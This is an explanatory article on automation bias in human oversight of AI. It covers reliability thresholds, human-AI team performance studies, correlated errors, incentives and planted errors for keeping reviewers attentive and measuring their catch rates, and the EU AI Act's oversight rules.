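Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 that people do worse with an aid that is less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. Researchers often cite this figure. Zhang and colleagues give the threshold as 70% to 75%.

Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies. An aid got 1 if people did significantly better with it than without it, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few aids got 2 for being significantly better than an aid that had scored 1, or −2 for being significantly worse than an aid that had scored −1. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

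Under these scores, a large effect in a small study counts as 0 if it isn't statistically significant, while a tiny effect in a large study can count as 1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the size of each effect, using 34 comparisons from their 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that any aid did harm, and without them there would be no threshold to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

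Even a precise average wouldn't apply to every job, because the result should also depend on how good people are without help. On the very difficult questions that Xu and colleagues used, even an AI that was usually wrong made people more accurate. An AI that is right 80% of the time could easily mislead a specialist who is right 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' coin-toss aid made people slower than they were with no aid, but not detectably less accurate.

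Reliability is also a poor measure when the thing people are looking for is rare. An alarm that never sounds is 98% reliable if only 2% of bags contain a weapon. One of the aids in the table was 95% reliable even though it missed 60% of the signals and 60% of its alarms were false. Rein and colleagues had this problem when assessing a tool that warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. The tool's reliability was well above the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below it if they counted none.

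Wickens and Dixon's threshold is therefore a rough warning about poor aids. It compares using an aid with using none, so it can't be used to choose between a 75% and an 85% accurate AI.

### The better AI might do best alone

A manager who worries that a better AI will make a clerk careless can also let that AI work alone, or go back to the clerk alone. Suppose the clerk gets 20% of entries wrong without AI. With either AI, she changes 4% of its correct entries to wrong ones, but she catches 70% of the weaker AI's errors and only 40% of the better one's.

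| Wrong entries per 1,000 | 75% or 85% accurate AI | 90% or 98% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 200 | 200 |
| Weaker AI with clerk | 105 | 66 |
| Better AI with clerk | 124 | 51 |
| Better AI alone | 150 | 20 |

In the first case, the weaker AI with the clerk gives the best result. In the second, the better AI alone gives the best result, because the clerk corrects 8 of its 20 errors but makes 39 correct entries wrong. Comparing only the two rows with both a clerk and an AI would not show this.

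If the person spoils no correct entries, the weaker AI and the person together make fewer errors than the better AI alone only when the person catches more than 1 − 1/*k* of the weaker AI's errors, the same threshold as before. So an upgrade can increase total errors only if the person and the weaker AI together made fewer errors than the better AI makes alone. False corrections raise the threshold. In the 75% and 85% example, it rises from 40% to 52% if the person spoils 4% of correct entries.

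Experiments suggest that teams don't often do that well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Teams tended to beat both members when the person was stronger than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The shortfall wasn't universal, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

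Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams did worse than the better member working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Their advantage over people alone was larger when the AI was the stronger member, which fits the evidence that joint performance rises with the AI's reliability. Teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

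In one exception, from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people deciding how much stock to order scored 0.534 with a language model's help, compared with 0.484 for the better of person and model working alone. In each case, the people and the model also had the output of a standard planning algorithm.

Seven medical studies show in more detail where teams gain and lose. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports how often clinicians were right before seeing the AI's advice, how often the AI was right, and how often the clinicians' final answers were right. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

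| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Both | Catch rate | False correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
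| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

Clinicians working with the AI were more accurate than either alone in the three studies where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, and less accurate than the AI alone in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI suppresses the corrections people would otherwise make, but in their knee-scan data, radiologists did worse than the AI mainly because they overruled it too often, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. The radiologists kept a wrong answer 238 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times.

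Clinicians in these studies had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them less willing to accept it than a reviewer who starts from the AI's output. The studies also used different people and tasks, so the table can't show what would happen if one hospital upgraded its AI.

### Why the two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the chance that the AI fails by the chance that the person fails gives the chance that both fail only if their failures are independent. Radpour (2026) uses this calculation in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* to argue that an AI with modest accuracy can still make a laboratory much safer. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, the calculation gives a 20% × 30% = 6% chance that both miss a hazard. Radpour concludes that adding the AI improves reliability from 80% to 94%.

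This is right only if the researcher is as likely to spot a hazard when the AI has missed it as when it hasn't. The joint miss rate is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed hazards that she also misses. If she relies on the AI and catches only 40% of the hazards it misses, together they miss 30% × 60% = 18%, three times Radpour's figure. If she stops looking altogether, they miss 30%, and the laboratory was safer without the AI. The AI helps only if she still catches more than a third of the hazards it misses. These calculations also assume that she acts on every hazard it flags.

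Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically, and calls this the most dangerous situation. But the table of projected benefits assumes independent errors throughout, even for a tired researcher on a night shift who spots only half the hazards. That researcher has a strong reason to lean on the AI, yet the table shows the largest benefit in her case, a gain of 35 percentage points.

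Errors can coincide even when nobody defers, because some cases are hard for everyone. Guo and colleagues give a formula for the chance that both are wrong:

*e*_H *e*_M + *ρ* √[*e*_H(1 − *e*_H) *e*_M(1 − *e*_M)]

Here *e*_H and *e*_M are the person's and the machine's error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With Radpour's figures, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint failure rate from 6% to 11.5%. The formula takes the person's error rate as given, but deference also raises that rate, so using the unaided person's 20% would still underestimate the joint failure rate.

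The large-bowel study in the table above shows both effects. If the endoscopists' unaided errors were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong in 6.3% of cases. Before the endoscopists saw any advice, both were wrong in 13.0%. After they saw it, their final answer and the AI's were both wrong in 15.7%. The endoscopists also overruled some correct advice, which brought their total error rate to 19.8%, about three times the 6.3% expected under independence. The AI still helped, since their unaided error rate was 23%, but much less than it would have if the errors were independent.

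If the person and the AI make their judgements separately, the person can't defer to the AI, but both may still miss the same things. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made systematically different mistakes. That is a good reason to combine independent opinions, but it doesn't show that someone who reads the AI's answer first will add as much.

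### When to choose the weaker AI

A weaker AI is defensible when the better one would prevent few additional errors that matter and people have been shown to catch most of the weaker one's mistakes. People using the weaker AI must also do better than the better AI working alone, unless the firm needs a person involved for another reason, such as a legal duty. A firm can test this by having staff use both systems on the same cases with known answers and counting the wrong final decisions, weighted by how serious they are. A manager who knows only that her staff spend less time on each case doesn't know enough to reject an upgrade. If the two systems are about equally accurate, as Boston's algorithms may have been, the simpler one may be the better choice because it is cheaper.

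Even when people catch far more of a weaker AI's errors, a firm that owns a better one can usually get better results by keeping it and planting known errors in its output than by switching back. Suppose the firm plants 100 errors in every thousand entries from an 85% accurate system, so that the system looks 75% accurate to the clerk. If she is as alert as she would be with a system that really was 75% accurate, and the better system's own errors are as easy to spot, she catches 70% of them and misses 45. She also misses 30 planted errors, which the firm can correct because it knows where they are. With the weaker system, she would have missed 75 real errors, none of them known to the firm.

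Planting that many errors would waste much of the clerk's time, and few firms would want to do it. The example shows that making an AI worse is a needlessly wasteful way to make people look harder. If the clerk relaxes because the supplier calls the system nearly perfect, the firm can tell her more frankly where it fails. If she can't tell which entries are doubtful, the firm can show her the system's confidence in each one, or ask for her own reading before she sees the system's. Such a change needs to recover only part of the lost catch rate to beat the weaker AI. With the 75% and 85% systems in the table, where her catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, raising it to 53% would be enough.

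## Ways to keep people attentive, and how well they work

What will raise a low catch rate depends on why it is low. A bonus might persuade an accounts clerk to open more scans, but it won't help her see an error in a scan she has already read closely. Researchers have tested remedies for weak incentives, scattered attention, rare errors and deference to the machine. Most of the tests lasted an hour or two, so there is little evidence on whether the benefits last through months of ordinary work.

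### Accountability and pay

One simple incentive is to tell people they will have to answer for their decisions, but results are mixed. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to justify how they had used the automation in a simulated flight, which made no difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful people are more likely to say they feel accountable. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, people made fewer errors if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

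A firm can also pay for each error caught. The clerk's half-minute check costs 0.20, and at 99% accuracy with a catch rate of 70%, she finds an error about once in 143 entries. A reward of about 29 per error would just cover her effort. The reward has to rise as errors become rarer, but she collects it less often, so the firm still pays only about 0.20 per entry. That is much cheaper than paying her for every correct entry, where the payment has to grow with the AI's accuracy. But someone must confirm that each correction is right, or she could earn money by changing entries that were already right.

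Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a related bonus for people who work out the answer themselves. Their model shows why a rational person may follow an AI that is less accurate than she is. She accepts its answer whenever

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(she is right) − *C*/(reward + penalty)

where *C* is the cost of her effort. If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny to her, she will follow an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is. A bonus of *C* divided by her chance of being right, paid when she solves the case correctly herself, cancels this.

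In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for solving the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving the image themselves only when the AI was unsure.

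| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people try far more often but barely changed their accuracy. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that size between two groups of 60 more than half the time, so it is doubtful that the gain was significant, as Holstein and colleagues report. The paper's weighting seems to treat the data as if they came from many more people. The group with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so it got about 15.4 images right in the five minutes, compared with 16.3 for the group with no bonus.

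The targeted bonus did best on the images where it should help, those that people usually judge better than the AI. Accuracy on these images was 57.3% with the bonus and 49.9% without it, though 60 people per group is too few to be sure of this difference also. Some participants admitted choosing to "solve" images only to collect the bonus, then entering the AI's answer.

Weak incentives may also make people seem less vigilant in laboratory studies than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested specialists on tasks from their own jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests the online workers had no reason to review the AI's advice properly. But specialists also know more, which could explain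 the difference equally well.

### Freeing and directing attention

In the 1993 flight simulator experiments, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. A firm can get some of the same benefit without an unreliable machine by occasionally handing the task back to the person. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor automated engine gauges while they steered and managed fuel. Everyone missed most failures at first. Some then monitored the gauges without the automation for ten minutes midway through the second of three sessions. Once the automation was back on, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

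The spell of manual work took only ten minutes and also kept people in practice, which Bainbridge thought automation would prevent. The experiment can't show whether one manual spell a week would be enough in an office. Part of the benefit may have come from making people look at the same gauges they later had to monitor. An hour of typing in invoices would probably help the clerk more than an hour on the phones.

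Reminders are easier to add, but people get used to them. After regulators investigated Autopilot, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to the feature. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says it wasn't yet clear whether the changes worked. Drivers got no training with the update, only a written summary they could skip. The drivers in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study had already learned to satisfy earlier reminders while looking away more.

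Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people who supervise AI agents for fewer approvals. A firm can let the agent take harmless steps alone, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and show the supervisor related changes in one batch. This should help if the supervisor has stopped reading because there are too many requests. But nobody looks at the steps the agent takes alone, and a mistake early in a batch can spoil everything after it. Mitchell and colleagues don't test these measures on agents.

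A better display may not make people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence is harmful if it leads people to stop looking sooner.

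### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Suppose the invoice software makes 20 errors in 1,000 entries, and the clerk catches eight of them when she checks everything. The firm now sends her only the 200 entries the software is least sure about, which contain 14 of the errors. Errors are more than three times as common in these entries, so she has more reason to look and gets more practice at finding them. If she catches 60% of the 14, that is still about eight errors, in a fifth of the time.

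However, she never sees the other six errors. If the software assigned high confidence to 14 of its 20 mistakes, she could catch at most six, even with perfect attention. Kelly and colleagues found that current language models often make such high-confidence mistakes.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that sends as few decisions as possible to an expert while keeping the share of AI errors that go unaudited below a chosen limit. This is a better target than a fixed number of reviews because the firm has to review more when the confidence scores are poor. But the limit doesn't cover errors that the expert reviews and misses. If 10% of errors go unaudited and the expert catches half of the rest, 55% of errors remain undetected.

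You can't tell how much human review a system needs from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Another method has the AI offer a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The AI acts alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that on some tasks people decide more accurately when they can choose only from such a set. But the restriction also prevents them from choosing the right answer when the set leaves it out. Sterz and colleagues also say that showing people confidence scores has inconsistent benefits.

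A firm that reviews only doubtful cases should therefore check some confident ones at random. A small sample won't find many errors. In the first example above, a sample of 80 of the 800 confident entries would contain 0.6 errors on average. But a sample that size would reveal a serious drop in accuracy, for example if a change of model made one confident entry in ten wrong.

### Making it harder to defer

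*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's answer. For example, they may have to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested these three designs with 199 people. People using the designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

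Deciding first would suit the clerk's work well. She would type in the amount from the scan before seeing the software's reading, and the software would then highlight any difference. She can't defer to 1,840 if she hasn't seen it, and she doesn't need to notice the swapped digits herself. But she still does the whole task, so the AI saves the firm hardly any labour. Deciding first makes sense for large payments or for a sample of invoices. In the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, doctors who decided first often kept their wrong answers after seeing correct advice, so less deference can also mean more false corrections.

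Explanations are a popular alternative, but they often fail to make people more critical. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The people and the AI together were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, Gegoff and colleagues found that showing more of a 90% reliable aid's reasoning barely changed how often people rejected its wrong recommendations (65% with the extra reasoning, 67% without). The extra reasoning did help people accept correct advice from the 65% reliable aid.

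Explanations seem to work better when they make checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the AI's answer took little effort compared with solving the problem alone. For software that reads invoices, a link to the line containing the total would meet that condition, but a paragraph explaining the software's confidence in the total would not.

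Training can also reduce deference, especially if people experience the system's failures instead of only hearing about them. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some encountered wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that the aid could make mistakes. Bahner and colleagues knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, which gave them a benchmark that many studies of complacency lack. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked significantly more of those readings, but still not all of them.

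Some people followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least. The experiment had too few participants (24) and wrong diagnoses to establish how much the training reduced such errors, and it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Dissanayake and colleagues found slight evidence, from only six people, that a programmer's alertness after a visible failure might fade after a single correct task.

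### Planting errors

Because weapons are rare in passengers' bags, airports use software that adds the image of a gun or knife to X-rays of real bags. The software then displays a message telling the screener that the image was false and whether she caught or missed it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, have a reason to look, and get feedback.

Laboratory experiments suggest that feedback is important for keeping people attentive. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded with a short burst of searches in which targets were common and people were told after each search whether they were right. People then kept a better threshold for deciding whether a target was present, even when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

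In the closest field test, by Epping and colleagues, including more cancerous cells among the feedback images led to fewer misses but more false alarms. A third of the images people labelled were there to give feedback, and few offices could devote that much of their work to it.

The signal detection model from earlier explains why false alarms rise. Suppose 2% of real entries are wrong, but the firm plants enough errors that the clerk sets her criterion as if 20% were. If her *d'* is 2, she catches about 12 of the 20 real errors in 1,000 entries instead of three, but she also flags about 43 more correct entries. The extra flags are worthwhile if she opens the scan to check each one, but not if she just changes the number.

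Planting a few errors takes little of the clerk's time, but planting enough to make errors seem common takes much more. She can check ten planted invoices per thousand real ones in five minutes. If almost all the real invoices were correct, the firm would have to plant about 250 wrong ones per thousand for a fifth of the invoices she sees to be wrong, and checking those would take her more than two hours. A few planted errors may still motivate her to check carefully if she knows they are there and that someone will ask about the ones she misses.

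### Measuring the catch rate

Planted errors have another advantage, which is that the firm knows how many there are. To estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *w*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *w*²

errors. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 96. If the AI makes one error per 1,000 outputs, the clerk would have to check some 96,000 outputs to meet that many natural errors. At 30 seconds each, that is 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. Someone else would then have to find every error she missed. With one planted error per hundred outputs, the firm needs 9,600 outputs, or two weeks.

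Comparing two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of their catch rate without planted errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24 in the same outputs, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%, which implies about 40 errors in total. But if both tend to overlook the same difficult errors, the real catch rate is lower than 75%.

A test should also count false corrections, because a reviewer who rejects every AI output will catch every error. *EduPanel* (2026) did this for experts reviewing an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but 40% of those in which it overlooked something.

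People can notice an AI error without changing their own answer. The experts had also rated the videos themselves, and they revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating. Many apparently recognised a bad AI rating and kept their own, so a firm that counted only revisions would learn little about what they had noticed. About a quarter of the AI ratings in this test were planted errors, so experts might catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use.

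Neither number measures effort directly, but a firm could also record how long people spend on each review and whether they open the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that fail to rise when the work gets more complex. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it to judge performance, and that people may learn to produce good numbers. For example, a clerk who knows the firm counts opened scans can open every scan without reading it. Reviewers may also get faster because they have become more skilled, which is another reason to measure the catch rate as well.

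### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Someone who knows that the firm makes them by swapping two digits will find swapped digits and may miss an invoice charged to the wrong account.

Researchers who test AI reviewers face the same problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in scientific papers, spreading 12 of them over three copies of each paper so that no copy had an unnatural number. It also kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. It warns that its types of error may still not match those that occur naturally. The AI's own past mistakes are probably the safest source of planted errors, but the collection will include only mistakes that somebody found,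 so it will contain too few of the kind that people overlook.

A planted error can also go undetected and end up in real use. Suppose the AI makes one natural error per 1,000 entries, the firm plants ten more, and this raises the clerk's catch rate from 40% to 60%. She then stops an extra 0.2 real errors per 1,000 entries but misses four planted ones. If the firm's software fails to remove just 5% of those four, 0.2 planted errors get through, which cancels the gain. The firm should therefore keep planted cases out of the live system, for example by using invented invoices that can't trigger a payment. No firm should plant a wrong drug dose in a real patient's record. With a coding agent, the firm would have to hold back each approved command until software confirmed that it wasn't a test.

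### Replacing the reviewer

An automated second check doesn't get bored, but it can still miss errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, because they missed partly different errors. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when a firm combines several systems.

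An AI checker can catch more errors when the firm pays for more checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure, and could look up the companies' accounts one line at a time. With one lookup it caught a third of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. It never missed an error on a line it had looked up, which gave it an advantage over people, who often do. However, the task was unusually easy to check because every error contradicted a published number.

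Suppose an AI checker catches 14 of the invoice software's 20 errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct entries. The clerk then checks only about 43 flagged entries, a third of which are real errors, and this takes her 22 minutes instead of more than eight hours. If she corrects nine in ten of those errors, about seven of the original 20 remain, compared with 12 when she checked everything herself and caught 40%. This works only if the checker can spot the first system's mistakes, and two copies of the same model may misread the same smudged digit.

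*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) correctly points out that handing the judgement to an AI doesn't remove the problem, because someone must then establish that the AI's judgement is correct. But people's judgement needs testing too. The same paper describes a court case in which invented precedents got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court. A firm can plant errors to find out whether a person or an AI is the better checker, and it can test the AI on thousands of them without tiring anyone.

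A firm should stop having people review the software's outputs if review costs more than the errors it would prevent, or if reviewers make more outputs wrong than they correct. It can often make errors less harmful instead, for example by holding payments for a day so that it can reverse them, or by capping the amount the software may pay without approval. A reviewer who checks in name only can be worse than none if everyone else assumes the work is safe because she signed it.

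### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment and medicine. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the law calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

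These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one had appeared and the rest were still in development.

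*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty will be hard to enforce and puts too much responsibility on providers. An overseer's awareness is difficult to inspect, and a provider could presumably claim to have enabled it with a paragraph in the manual. The article also argues that focusing on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a supplier of recruitment software can't control whether an employer gives its staff ten seconds per candidate. The Act separately requires employers and other users to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but it sets no minimum share of errors that those people must catch.

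Awareness is also only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job well. Someone supervising a fleet of self-driving cars on an uneventful night may know about automation bias and still be unable to concentrate. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says too many people regard human oversight as a "panacea". Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that institutions should have to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

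In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from a simulated cockpit's automation. It didn't make them any better at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. This suggests that the Article 14 duty on awareness could help a recruiter reject a bad recommendation, but might do little to help someone notice what an AI has left out.

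The same experiment found that crews of two made as many of these errors as people working alone. That matters for Article 14's stricter rule on systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person independently catches 40% of false matches, requiring both to agree would stop 64%. The benefit shrinks if the second person knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match.
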